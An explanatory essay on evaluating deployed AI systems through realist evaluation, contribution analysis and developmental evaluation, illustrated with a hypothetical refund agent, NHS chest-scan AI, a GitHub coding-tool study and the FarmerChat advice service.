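Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, buy the same refund agent in the same configuration. At each firm, the agent proposes 1,000 refunds above €100 each month, and 50 of them are wrong. Staff review all 1,000. Alder's reviewers stop 40 of the wrong refunds (80 per cent) and Birch's stop 5 (10 per cent). The combined rate, 45 per cent, is far from the rate at either firm.

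An evaluator might start with these two configurations:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 40 claims per reviewer per day; managers track mistakes | 200 claims per reviewer per day; managers track only speed |
| Mechanism: what the system offers | A proposed refund, a summary and a link to the order | The same |
| Mechanism: how reviewers respond | They open the order and compare it with the policy | They read the summary and approve by habit |
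| Outcome | 10 wrong refunds paid per month | 45 wrong refunds paid per month |

In Pawson and Tilley's four-stage cycle, the evaluator first states the theory, using documents and interviews with the people who designed and run the programme. Here the theory is that reviewers check claims properly when they have enough time.

In the next stage, the evaluator collects data on every part of the theory. Staffing records give the number of claims per reviewer. The system's logs show how long each claim stayed open and whether the reviewer looked at the order. Interviews can reveal what reviewers think their job is. To measure the outcome, the evaluator can plant the same invalid claims at both firms, because neither firm otherwise knows how many wrong refunds its staff approve.

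The third stage tests the theory by comparing groups, including groups within one firm. If time is what matters, Birch's reviewers should do much better in quiet hours. Suppose they stop only 6 of 50 planted claims even when they have as much time per claim as Alder's staff. The evaluator must then consider other explanations, such as that they don't know the refund policy. To test this one, the evaluator gives them 50 similar claims with the agent's recommendation hidden, and they stop 38. They evidently know the policy well enough, so they seem to be relying on the recommendation instead of their own judgement.

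In the last stage, the evaluator revises the theory. Extra time alone doesn't produce careful checking at Birch, so hiring more reviewers might achieve little. Asking reviewers to record a decision before they see the recommendation looks more promising, and the firm can test that with new planted claims.

The theory may need revising again, because a successful programme can change the conditions that made it work. Pawson and Tilley mention young people who learned how town-centre security cameras operated and staged mock fights to waste police time. Something similar could happen at Alder if the supplier improved the model. Suppose only 20 of its 1,000 large refunds a month are wrong. Reviewers see so few mistakes that they start to skim, and they stop only 6 of the 20. The firm now pays 14 wrong refunds a month instead of 10, although the model has become more accurate.

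Both firms would qualify for a certificate that required "staff on hand for claims above €100". The evaluation suggests a better condition, such as requiring reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation. Pawson and Tilley say that realist evaluation never gives a pass or fail verdict, so the certifier would still have to choose a threshold, for instance that reviewers must stop at least 45 of 50 planted claims.

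### Theories about AI in pathology

King, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *What Works Where and How for Uptake and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, carried out the first stage of this cycle for AI tools that help pathologists examine tissue for cancer and other diseases. They searched research databases and the websites of professional bodies, found 1,433 records and kept 101 relevant documents. They did not screen the documents for rigour because they wanted people's ideas about how the tools might help, including ideas that had no evidence behind them.

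The review produced four configurations:

| What the tool does | Particular setting | Expected response | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and measures | None | The pathologist trusts the figures and uses them | Greater efficiency and accuracy |
| Marks regions of interest | None | The pathologist is confident that nothing is missing and examines fewer slides | Greater efficiency |
| Gives a second opinion | Smaller, non-specialist department | The pathologist accepts the opinion | Greater accuracy |
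| Screens out negative cases | Specialised team | The team is confident that all positive cases remain and reviews fewer cases | Less work |

All four assume that the tool is easy to use and fits the existing workflow, that users took part in its design, and that pathologists had a say in adopting it. The last three also assume that the tool can explain its results.

AI may improve accuracy more in small departments than in specialised teams. Pathologists in a large cancer centre can consult colleagues and order further tests, so they may already catch almost everything, which leaves more room for AI to save time than to improve accuracy. A pathologist in a small department has fewer people to ask. If this is right, a trial in a specialist centre could find no gain in accuracy from a tool that would improve it elsewhere.

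King and colleagues call these theories tentative and had not tested them with data. Their sources contained little about how pathologists would react to the tools, so much of that column is based on general theories of how people adopt technology. The researchers planned to refine the configurations through interviews and then test them in an evaluation.

The table omits bad outcomes, which is a serious gap for safety. Trust improves accuracy only when the tool is right. If the tool wrongly screens out a cancer, the team's confidence in it makes the mistake harder to catch. King and colleagues question the emphasis on explanations, because current methods rarely reveal much about an individual decision. They suggest that rigorous evaluation would be a better basis for trust.

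Some later evidence fits the idea that accuracy alone doesn't lead people to use a tool. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* summarises a 2022 study of three radiology departments with highly accurate AI tools, in which only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer engaged with them. Explanations were necessary for engagement but not sufficient. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (2026) reports that doctors who worried about slow X-ray reports were more likely to think an AI tool was worth trying. One of them said reports could take two or three hours on busy days, while another doctor found a wait of an hour and a half acceptable and questioned the need for the tool. These studies help explain why people used or ignored a tool, but they don't establish that patients did better as a result.

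### Chest diagnostics in the NHS

Completed realist evaluations of deployed AI systems seem to be very rare. A short literature search covering 2024 to 2026 found none, though it may have missed some. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) used realist methods to review existing literature, but did not evaluate a deployed system. Researchers have completed realist evaluations of other hospital programmes. *Implementing recommended falls prevention practices for older patients in hospitals in England* (2025) took theories from a literature review and examined them in hospitals, the step King and colleagues had yet to take.

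*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) covers a similar subject but doesn't use realist evaluation. It examines a £21 million programme to introduce AI for chest scans in 66 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS). The trusts belonged to 12 regional networks, each of which chose a tool for its members. The researchers interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. They organised their findings with NASSS, a framework that sorts influences on a technology's adoption under headings such as the technology, its expected value, the staff and the wider health system. Unlike a realist configuration, NASSS doesn't require evaluators to predict which combination of conditions will produce which response.

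NHS England expected the tools to enter clinical use from December 2023. The first sites started using them in May 2024, and by June 2025 they were running in 43 of the 66 trusts. Differences between the products explain little of the variation, because nine of the ten networks studied chose one of two suppliers and the tenth had not finished choosing.

Local conditions mattered a great deal. Trusts stored their scans in different computer systems, so staff often had to connect the AI tool to each one separately. A network that had already standardised its systems avoided this. Trusts also had their own safety and data-protection forms, and many would not accept a form designed for the whole network. In one trust, a safety officer sped up approval by assessing the hazards during a project meeting. Work also went faster where there was a dedicated project manager, since elsewhere clinical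 staff had to fit the project around their other duties.

The programme required staff to finish their own assessment of a scan before looking at the AI result, much like the change proposed for Birch. Ramsay and colleagues could not study whether staff did this, because the delays meant most of their research took place before the tools were in use. A realist evaluator could predict that radiologists follow this order when their list is short and look at the AI result first when the list is long. If the imaging system records when each person opens the AI result, the evaluator could use its logs to test that prediction. The networks also gave different groups of staff access to the results, which would allow further comparisons.

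*Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) also uses NASSS to examine how an AI tool fared in practice. Such studies can supply the first stage of a realist evaluation, but evaluators still have to turn the listed influences into predictions and test them.

### How far to trust the explanations

Evaluators often disagree about what counts as context and what counts as mechanism. The *Supplementary Guide* defines a mechanism as a programme's resources combined with people's responses, but in its gunpowder example the spark alone is the mechanism. *How do oilcloth sessions work?*, a study of a method for putting programmes into practice, locates mechanisms in social relations and context as well as in individuals, which makes context and mechanism even harder to separate.

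The distinction can matter in practice. Birch's reviewers may have approved every claim by habit long before the firm bought the agent, in which case the habit is part of the context. Or they may have stopped checking because the agent was nearly always right, in which case the habit is a response to the agent. Approval records from before the purchase would help to show which happened. The label is worth debating only if those records would change what the evaluator predicts or recommends.

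The skills and resources the method requires are a bigger obstacle. Pawson and Tilley admit that it takes advanced skills in theory, research design and data analysis, and the *Supplementary Guide* advises against it when money, staff or outcome data are lacking. Comparing combinations of conditions adds to these demands because it requires many cases. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a trust has a project manager or a standardised computer system, can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. Even the 66 NHS trusts would provide an average of only about two examples per combination, and some combinations would probably have none. An evaluator usually has to concentrate on one or two conditions that someone could change.

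The most serious weakness of realist evaluation is that evaluators can find a plausible explanation for almost any pattern after seeing the results. Pawson and Tilley describe an evaluation of a college course in Canadian prisons that compared actual and predicted rates of staying out of prison. In one high-risk group, 69 per cent of those aged 16 to 21 stayed out, against a prediction of 43 per cent, while those aged 22 to 30 did about as well as predicted. One proposed explanation was that the course sheltered the youngest men from prison culture. Pawson and Tilley are right to present this as a hypothesis still in development, because it came from one of dozens of comparisons. If a programme had no effect on anyone and an evaluator made 40 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5 per cent level would be 87 per cent.

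Another of their examples is less convincing than they suggest. To deter burglars in a district of Charlotte, North Carolina, some builders agreed to install plug-in appliances only once a house was occupied. Thefts of these appliances fell from 4.0 to 1.6 per 100 houses among the 12 builders who took part, but they also fell from 4.1 to 1.8 among the 47 who didn't. Pawson and Tilley attribute this to thieves expecting less reward throughout the area. That is possible, especially as thefts rose slightly in the city's other police districts, but anything else that reduced theft in this district would have produced the same figures. This is a good reason to keep the comparison group when looking for mechanisms.

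Evaluators can reduce the danger by writing down their predictions, including what would contradict them, before they look at the data. Under the reporting standards by Wong and colleagues, which a panel of 35 experts helped to develop, evaluators should report their initial theory and how the analysis changed. A theory that correctly predicts results at a third firm deserves much more confidence than one that only explains the results at Alder and Birch.

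The method is also difficult to apply to AI because "mechanism" originally referred mainly to human reasoning. Pawson and Tilley contrast a campaign to make people brush their teeth, which works only if they act on it, with adding fluoride to drinking water, which works on anyone who drinks it. They consider programmes like fluoridation rare. Much of the refund agent works like fluoride, since the guardrail refers a €150 payment to staff whatever anyone thinks of it.

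Some definitions of "mechanism" are broad enough to include software. *Protocol for a realist evaluation of a COPD clinical pathway in Saskatchewan* (2026) defines mechanisms as "underlying entities, processes, or structures" that produce outcomes in particular contexts. This would cover how Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lost the answer options. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) proposes "linking mechanisms" that connect a system's behaviour, people's use of it and the results. One example is a recruiter who defaults to the candidates the software ranks highest.

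This is a reasonable extension of the theory, but the two kinds of mechanism require different evidence. An engineer can restore the missing answer options and run the test again. Asking the model why it failed is much less useful than interviewing a reviewer, because the model's stated reasons can be as unreliable as Astra's were. Suppose the agent fetches the wrong policy passage and proposes a €150 refund that isn't due, and a reviewer at Birch approves it without looking. The evaluator can use the retrieval logs to explain the agent's mistake, but has to study how people work at Birch to find out why the reviewer missed it.

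## Contribution analysis of deployed systems

Realist evaluators learn by comparing cases, such as the reviewers at Alder and Birch. A shop that turns on its refund agent for every customer on the same day has no second case or control group, only figures from before and after. If complaints fall but the shop also changed other things in the same months, those figures can't show whether the agent helped.

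Contribution analysis is a method for judging whether an intervention was among the causes of a change. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) reports that the evaluator John Mayne introduced it in 1999 to help managers make better use of monitoring data. At that time, he still thought comparison with a control group was the better way to establish causes. He later argued that in complex settings nobody can isolate a programme from everything around it, so evaluators should gather the best available evidence that it contributed to the result.

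BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* uses the term *causal package* for a combination of factors that together produce a change. The intervention is never the only factor. The refund agent, for example, can't reduce complaints unless the payment service works and customers are willing to use the agent. The agent may be a necessary part of the package without being sufficient by itself. A different package, such as one that includes hiring more staff, might also have reduced complaints.

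### Six steps and the conditions for a credible claim

Mayne's method has six steps:

1. State the cause-and-effect question.
2. Build a *theory of change*, an explicit account of the steps and assumptions by which the intervention should produce its results.
3. Gather the existing evidence on each part of that theory.
4. Assemble the contribution claim and assess the challenges to it.
5. Look for more evidence where the claim is weak.
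6. Revise the claim, and return to step 4 if necessary.

TASO's *Contribution analysis*, guidance from an English charity that works on evaluation in higher education, lists four conditions for a credible claim of contribution: the programme has a reasoned theory of change, its activities took place, evidence confirms that the expected chain of results occurred, and the evaluator has assessed other influences and ruled them out or recognised their part. Mayne's 2011 version has a fifth, that the evaluator has disproved alternative explanations.

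An agent that had no effect on complaints could still meet the first three conditions. It might answer every request within minutes, as planned, while complaints fell because of a new courier. A claim's credibility therefore depends mostly on how well the evaluator has tested the other explanations.

### Fewer complaints at the shop

In this hypothetical case, the shop launched its agent in March. It moved most regions to a faster courier in April, and in May it extended the return period for unwanted goods from 30 to 45 days. Between February and June, refund requests fell from 10,000 to 9,000 a month, and complaints fell from 500 to 300.

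| Subject of complaint | February | June |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or unanswered refund requests | 200 | 90 |
| Late deliveries | 150 | 100 |
| Refused returns | 100 | 60 |
| Other | 50 | 50 |

The agent can't make parcels arrive sooner, so the evaluator first narrows the question to whether the agent helped reduce complaints about slow refunds.

According to the theory of change, the agent replies within minutes, where staff used to take three days, so customers get their money sooner and fewer complain about waiting. The theory assumes that the agent's decisions are at least as good as the staff's, that the payment service pays promptly and that dissatisfied customers can still find out how to complain.

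The shop's existing records show that replies became much faster and that complaints about slow refunds fell by more than half. Before accepting the theory, the evaluator lists other explanations and decides what evidence would count against each.

| Rival explanation | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Parcels arrive sooner, so fewer customers ask for refunds | Complaints fell by a similar proportion where the old courier still delivers |
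| The longer return period leaves fewer requests in dispute | Complaints fell by a similar proportion for faulty goods, which customers could already return for a year |
| Complaints always fall between February and June | Earlier years show no such fall |
| Customers can no longer find out how to complain | Disputes through customers' banks and bad reviews didn't rise |
| The agent pays refunds that the policy doesn't allow | A sample of its payments matches the policy |

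If either of the last two explanations is right, the agent did help cause the fall, but the shop wouldn't want to call that a success.

Suppose the evaluator looks at refunds for faulty goods in the regions that kept the old courier. Complaints about slow refunds there fell from 2.0 to 1.1 per 100 requests. Neither the new courier nor the new return period explains the fall well. Complaints didn't fall similarly in earlier years, and a sample of payments matches the policy. But bank disputes rose from 20 to 35 a month, and several of the customers involved say they couldn't reach a person.

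The revised claim might be that the agent helped reduce complaints about slow refunds by answering faster, while a smaller number of customers took their disputes to their banks. This is more useful to the shop than the original claim because it identifies something to fix. It also doesn't attribute the whole drop of 110 complaints to the agent. At February's rate, 9,000 requests would have produced 180 complaints instead of 200, so 20 of the 110 may reflect fewer requests.

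### Two safeguards and one reduction

A manager may still want to know how much each cause contributed to an improvement. Even complete experimental data may not give a single answer. Suppose the shop tests its agent on the same difficult requests in four configurations and counts how often it violates the refund policy.

| Configuration (constructed) | Violations | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
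| No safeguard | 10% | – |
| Filter only | 4% | 6 |
| Better instructions only | 5% | 5 |
| Both | 3.5% | 6.5 |

The separate reductions add up to 11 points, more than the original 10 points of violations. The joint reduction is only 6.5 points because the safeguards largely prevent the same violations. The filter alone lets through 40 per cent of violations and the instructions alone let through 50 per cent, so if they worked independently, 10 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2 per cent, would remain. If the instructions prevented only violations that the filter would also have caught, 4 per cent would remain. The measured 3.5 per cent is much closer to this second figure.

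The credit for each safeguard depends on which one the shop adds first. A filter added first removes 6 points and leaves 0.5 for the instructions. If the instructions come first, they remove 5 points and leave 1.5 for the filter. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, averages each safeguard's contribution over all possible orders:

- Filter: (6 + 1.5) / 2 = 3.75 points
- Instructions: (5 + 0.5) / 2 = 2.75 points

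These shares add up to 6.5 points, but they don't predict what would happen if the shop removed a safeguard. Removing only the filter would raise violations by 1.5 points, not 3.75, and removing only the instructions would raise them by 0.5 points, not 2.75.

The shares also don't show why the safeguards overlap. Both may stop the same obvious violations and miss the same subtle ones, in which case the shop needs a different kind of safeguard. Or the new instructions may change the model's wording so that the filter catches fewer of the remaining violations, and adjusting the filter might be enough. Both explanations fit the same four results and Shapley values, so the shop would have to read the trajectories to tell them apart.

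A supplier who tests each safeguard alone can't calculate these shares, because the calculation also requires the result for both together. With ten safeguards, an exact calculation requires results for all 1,024 combinations. The live shop has even less data, because it has no results for the new courier and return period without the agent.

### From more code to more software

A theory of change is most informative when someone measures every link. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) came close to this for AI coding tools in a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, although they used a comparison group instead of contribution analysis.

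Programmers there save related changes as a *commit*, then open a *pull request* to ask others to review the changes and merge them into a project. Finally, they package a version of the project as a *release*. The researchers compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from exactly one year earlier, because current non-adopters might be using AI privately. The table gives the estimated changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

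| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

In the headline results, coding activity measured by commits rose by as much as 180 per cent, while releases rose by 30 per cent. Each figure is the sum of the separate estimates in its row, but the release figure leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases. If the commit figure leaves them out too, commits rose by about 145 per cent, which is still much more than releases.

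The sums also assume that the tools' effects are additive. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted the tool in 2022 and the agent estimates come from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the study didn't follow one group through all three generations. As with the filter and the instructions, the tools' joint effect could differ from the sum of their separate effects.

More releases didn't lead to more use. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Downloads of new apps in Google's Play Store and new extensions in the Chrome Web Store didn't rise either. App ratings are an imperfect measure of use, and new software may take longer than three months to find users.

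Demirer and colleagues tested several rival explanations. Developers might adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool seem effective. To check this, they applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI. Its long-run effect on commits was 23 per cent, far below the 109 per cent for agents working alongside developers. The average number of lines per commit also didn't fall, which suggests that agents weren't just splitting the same work into more commits.

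The reason the chain weakens is less certain. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood's summary from the MIT Sloan School of Management, calls human bottlenecks "the culprit". The researchers' model fits that account. It treats AI output and human work as strong complements, so more code is of little use without more people to review and finish it. Under their estimates, unlimited code would raise the output of the next stage by at most about 59 per cent if human work there stayed the same.

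However, they chose those values to match the observed decline for autocomplete, so the fit is weak evidence for the cause. Records of how long pull requests waited for review would be a better test. If waiting times hadn't grown, a shortage of reviewers would be a less likely explanation. The researchers also say they can't tell whether the new apps had few users because of low quality or because people have limited attention.

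For the refund agent, a supplier's evidence that the model drafts replies twice as fast addresses the first link in this chain. The shop would still need to measure whether customers receive correct refunds sooner.

### Choosing between contribution analysis and an experiment

The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, supplements the Magenta Book, the Treasury's handbook on evaluation. The guidance tells evaluators to consider experiments first and rule out those that are infeasible or inappropriate. It also tells them to be open to quasi-experiments, which compare groups that differ for reasons other than random assignment. Both approaches are often easier with AI than with a new road, because the people running a digital service can control who gets access and when.

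If an organisation can't withhold a system from anyone, it can randomise when people receive access, or randomly encourage some people to use it. The guidance recommends theory-based methods, including contribution analysis and realist evaluation, when AI is introduced alongside other changes in a complex system, when its outcomes are hard to predict, or when evaluators need to know how and for whom it works. Evaluators can also combine these methods with an experiment. One of the guidance's hypothetical cases applies contribution analysis to a chatbot on a government website.

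This order makes sense for the refund agent because the shop could have run a randomised trial before the launch. Mayne's objection that nobody can isolate a programme from its setting is weak when software can route each request separately, but stronger in a case like the NHS chest-scan programme, where each trust had its own systems and procedures.

The UK guidance also asks evaluators to collect baseline data before launch and to specify which AI model the service used. The shop would have struggled to start its analysis without February's complaint records.

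The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* (2026) describes good practice at each of the method's six steps. In an accompanying post, the group says an internal assessment found that its evaluators underused the method or used it inconsistently.

The group wants evaluators to explain how the change happened before working out the intervention's part in it. At the shop, that means starting with why customers complain and why fewer complained in June. An evaluator who starts by asking how the agent reduced complaints may never look at the courier. The group also wants people affected by the intervention to take part at every step. Customers who gave up on the agent, for instance, could have told the evaluator about the bank disputes much earlier.

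### Bias, weak tests and missing numbers

The World Bank group expects evaluators to move back and forth between theory and evidence, revising the theory as they go. This helps them learn, but it also makes confirmation bias hard to detect. As in realist evaluation, evaluators can reduce this risk by making predictions before looking at new data, such as July's complaints.

Other safeguards make it harder to overlook unwelcome evidence. Nielsen and Lemire describe tables that record, for each piece of evidence, which link it concerns, whether it confirms or refutes that link, and how strong it is. In the Institute of Development Studies' *CDI@10*, Giel Ton recommends focusing on the links that a critical insider or a sceptical outsider would most likely challenge. At the shop, a member of the complaints team might ask whether complaints fell or the agent just stopped recording them. These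 safeguards work only if someone other than the agent's supplier chooses the difficult questions.

Evaluators may also list rival explanations without testing them seriously. The Relevant Explanation Finder, which Lemire and colleagues proposed in 2012, gives them a systematic way to examine rivals and other influences. *Contribution tracing* goes further by asking how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. For a claim C and evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

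odds of C after seeing E = odds of C before × P(E | C) / P(E | not C).

Suppose the evaluator starts with a 50 per cent belief that the agent helped to reduce complaints. Faster replies would be 95 per cent likely if it had helped and 80 per cent likely if it hadn't, so observing them raises the belief only to 54 per cent. The fall in complaints about faulty goods in the old courier's regions is a much stronger test. If that fall were 70 per cent likely with the agent's help and 10 per cent likely without it, observing it alone would raise the belief from 50 to 88 per cent.

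These probabilities are judgements, and a biased evaluator can choose convenient ones. Multiplying the ratios for several pieces of evidence from the same source also exaggerates their weight. The method is still useful because it makes the evaluator state why a piece of evidence favours the claim over its rivals, and a critic can then dispute the numbers.

Nielsen and Lemire quote two experienced users of contribution analysis who couldn't promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. Careful tests take time, so it is better for a team with limited staff to test two important rival explanations properly than to mention ten.

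The lack of an effect size is harder to remedy. Ton, Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that most contribution analyses don't quantify the intervention's share, although the people who commission them often want to know it. They explored ways to indicate its size, and later work developed scores that rank the importance of different causes. Such a ranking could help the shop decide what to improve next, but it can't show that the agent meets a certificate's limit on wrong refunds, which requires checking a sample of refunds against the policy.

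A randomised trial could still measure the agent's effect on complaints about slow refunds. But the trial would run with the new courier and return period in place, so it couldn't determine how much each change contributed to the fall in complaints between February and June.

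## Developmental evaluation of systems that keep changing

In *developmental evaluation*, the evaluator works with a team that is still changing its programme or product, and gives the team evidence for its next decision. In contribution analysis, by contrast, the evaluator examines a change that has already happened.

Patton (2010), in *Developmental Evaluation Defined and Positioned*, traces the method to a contract disagreement that arose while he was evaluating a leadership programme for small towns in Minnesota. For the first two and a half years he did *formative evaluation*, which improves a design until it is ready for a final test. He was then due to begin *summative evaluation*, which judges whether the settled design works and whether others should adopt it. He told the staff to stop making changes, because he could attribute results to the programme only if it stayed the same.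 They refused because immigrants were moving into the area and each new group of participants needed something different. Patton offered to keep evaluating while they kept changing the programme, and made up the name "developmental evaluation" on the spot.

The arrangement lasted more than six years, with a different evaluation design each year and no final report. The foundation's board still had to decide on funding, and Patton's records of the team's changes and their results helped it do so.

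Formative and developmental evaluation can be hard to tell apart. The shop is improving a settled design if it rewrites an unclear instruction so that its refund agent applies the same policy more reliably, but it is developing a different design if it decides that the agent should stop handling some kinds of refund. Fast feedback isn't enough to make an evaluation developmental. Patton gives the example of police who use fresh data to move officers to districts where crime is rising but don't develop a new approach.

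Some teams use developmental evaluation to arrive at a design, which then goes through formative and summative evaluation, while others never expect to settle on one. A certifier needs the team to settle on a design, at least for a while.

The evaluator usually joins the team, attends its meetings, collects data and helps interpret them. *Developmental Evaluation in Theory versus Practice* (Esper, Fatehi and Baylor, 2021) adds that the evaluator helps carry out changes while staying impartial and leaving the decisions to the team.

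### A new search program for the refund agent

In this constructed example, the shop wants to replace the agent's keyword search with one that compares meanings. An evaluator works with the engineers and the refund staff. They first test both searches on 200 recorded complaints. The new one finds the right policy passage 186 times, compared with 164 for the old one. The shop then uses the new search for half of all incoming requests, chosen at random.

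After a week, the evaluator notices in the logs that the agent has refunded 16 faulty items more than a year old when using the new search program, compared with one when using the old program. All the items cost less than €100, so none of the payments went to staff for approval. In 14 of the 16 trajectories, the search program had fetched a page about goodwill payments, under which the shop may refund an older item to keep a loyal customer. The page is genuine and relevant, so a test of the search program would count it as a correct result. But staff had always decided who should get such a payment, and nobody had written that down.

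The evaluator asks which refunds the agent should decide at all, although the engineers could simply hide the page. The head of refunds doesn't want the agent to make goodwill payments, so the engineers change its permissions. The guardrail now checks the delivery date in the order and sends any refund for an item over a year old to staff.

The engineers also write a *regression test*, which they will run after every later change to check that an old fault hasn't come back. It contains the 16 complaints, which must all go to staff, and 16 similar complaints about newer items, which the agent must still refund by itself. Once every customer's request goes through the new search program, staff have about 30 more claims a week to review. The team next asks whether staff are still checking the claims properly.

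Patton uses the term *double-loop learning* for correcting a problem and also questioning the assumptions behind it. He retells the surgeon Atul Gawande's account of US military doctors who were saving some wounded soldiers from blindness. The doctors asked why there were so many severe eye injuries, and learned that soldiers found their protective goggles too ugly to wear. They recommended better-looking eyewear, and the injury rate fell.

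The random split made it much easier for the evaluator to identify the cause of the extra refunds. Without it, a bad batch of kettles reaching the end of its first year could also have explained them. In his comparison of evaluation styles, Patton calls counterfactuals (accounts of what would have happened otherwise) meaningless in complex settings because too many things interact. That is too strong for software that can send each request down either of two routes, and Patton himself lists randomised trials among the methods a developmental evaluator may use.

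### Three pilots at USAID

Esper and colleagues studied three pilots that a consortium ran between 2016 and 2019 for USAID, the US government's development agency. Each had one full-time evaluator. The first worked with a network of nearly 60 organisations in Cambodia that tried to increase the number of children living in safe families. The second worked in an innovation hub at USAID's headquarters. The third was assigned to help a USAID bureau manage its knowledge better.

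The researchers rated how far each pilot followed eight principles that Patton set out in 2016.

| Principle | What it requires | Cambodia | Innovation hub | Knowledge management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental purpose | Help people develop something new | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Evaluation rigour | Gather data systematically and question assumptions | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Utilisation focus | Produce findings that people will use | Yes | Yes | No |
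| Innovation niche | Work where people have agreed to innovate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complexity perspective | Expect uncertainty and adapt the evaluation to it | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Systems thinking | Attend to relationships, perspectives and boundaries | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Co-creation | Develop the innovation and its evaluation together | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Timely feedback | Report findings as they emerge | Partly | Yes | Partly |

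In Cambodia, USAID sometimes wanted to see findings before the evaluator shared them with the organisations concerned. This slowed the feedback and made the work less collaborative. Managing relations with so many organisations also took a lot of the evaluator's time.

The knowledge management pilot never got past its start-up phase. The bureau was reorganising, leaders left, the government shut down, and nobody decided which team the evaluator should join. Staff treated her as an "extra set of hands" for one-off tasks. Developmental evaluation is supposed to suit uncertain conditions, but Patton told the consortium that it also needs a coherent organisation. Esper and colleagues recommend checking throughout that people still support the evaluation, and ending it early if they don't. An embedded evaluator would be of little use to the shop if nobody had the authority to change the agent's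 permissions.

In the two completed pilots, the researchers recorded 39 outcomes that the evaluation had contributed to. They classed 28 as positive, two as negative and nine as both. This is fairly weak evidence that the method improves programmes. The researchers belonged to the consortium that ran the pilots, although they didn't do the evaluations themselves. Their main sources were the evaluators' own monthly logs and interviews. They asked other people to confirm some of the outcomes but not all, and counted products of the evaluation as outcomes too. They also didn't compare the pilots with programmes that used another kind of evaluation. The failed pilot may be more useful, because its problems are easy to recognise and an organisation can look for them before it hires anyone.

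### Mentors for AI teams

*Beyond technical adequacy* (2025), published in the journal *Evaluation*, applies ideas from developmental, realist and empowerment evaluation to AI. Empowerment evaluation helps the people affected by a programme to evaluate it themselves. The article follows 12 organisations in a mentoring programme. CEIMIA's *Scaling responsible artificial intelligence solutions* describes the programme as a Global Partnership on AI initiative in which experts advise teams that are struggling to expand the use of their responsible AI products.

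All 12 organisations added between three and seven evaluation criteria within six months. A European company began by evaluating its knowledge-management AI system on accuracy and speed, and ended with nine criteria. The system was 97 per cent accurate in technical tests, but only 34 per cent of the people concerned were satisfied with it. A team building a sign-language avatar included deaf people as fellow evaluators. The avatar scored 94 per cent for technical accuracy, but it favoured urban styles of signing, and 78 per cent of its training data came from urban signers.

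The article proposes five principles based on such cases: accept several kinds of evidence, share authority over the evaluation with the people affected, adapt it to local conditions, keep revising the criteria, and question the evaluation itself. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that mentored teams built better or safer systems. A longer list of criteria also isn't an improvement in itself.

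Some of its figures are also inconsistent and should be read with caution. It reports a result for 14 of 18 organisations, but only 12 organisations took part, and 18 was the number of people interviewed. It pairs the 34 per cent figure with 97 per cent accuracy in one passage and 89 per cent in another. The avatar is still a good example of a fault that an overall accuracy score can hide.

### Four levels and a farming chatbot

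The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) gives more specific instructions for AI products in low- and middle-income countries. It divides evaluation into four levels, each with a minimum set of checks. The center's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* applies these levels to FarmerChat, Digital Green's advice service for around 1.6 million farmers in six countries.

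| Level | Question | Evidence from FarmerChat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Further training raised average recall on one crop-advice benchmark from 0.26 to above 0.5 |
| 2. Product | Do people start using the product and keep using it? | Completed sign-ups rose by 21% after the removal of lengthy registration requirements |
| 3. User | Does it change what users think, feel and do? | In a Kenyan survey, about seven in ten users said they had acted on its advice |
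| 4. Impact | Does it improve lives, for example through higher incomes? | Randomised trials under way, no results given |

Recall means the share of correct responses that the model retrieved, so a value just above 0.5 would mean that it missed nearly half. The gains were also uneven across crops. At the second level, waiving mobile data charges was associated with 31 per cent more queries, but more queries don't necessarily mean better harvests. The survey relies on farmers' own reports, and people who had given up on the app may have been less likely to answer. One of the two people who wrote the account is Digital Green's chief executive. The two writers say that the survey can't replace a trial, though it helped to justify the cost of one. FarmerChat has therefore demonstrated progress at the first two levels and has some self-reported evidence at the third, but the trials are still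 needed to establish whether farmers are better off.

The name of the first level, "model evaluation", can cause confusion. In the playbook's policy brief, this level covers the whole AI system, including its data and software. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* describes the same level as testing whether the AI model produces the desired responses. A buyer who hears that a product has passed Level 1 should ask which of the two the team tested. The minimum test is also small, at 30 to 50 typical interactions. If a system handles 50 independent cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be almost 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

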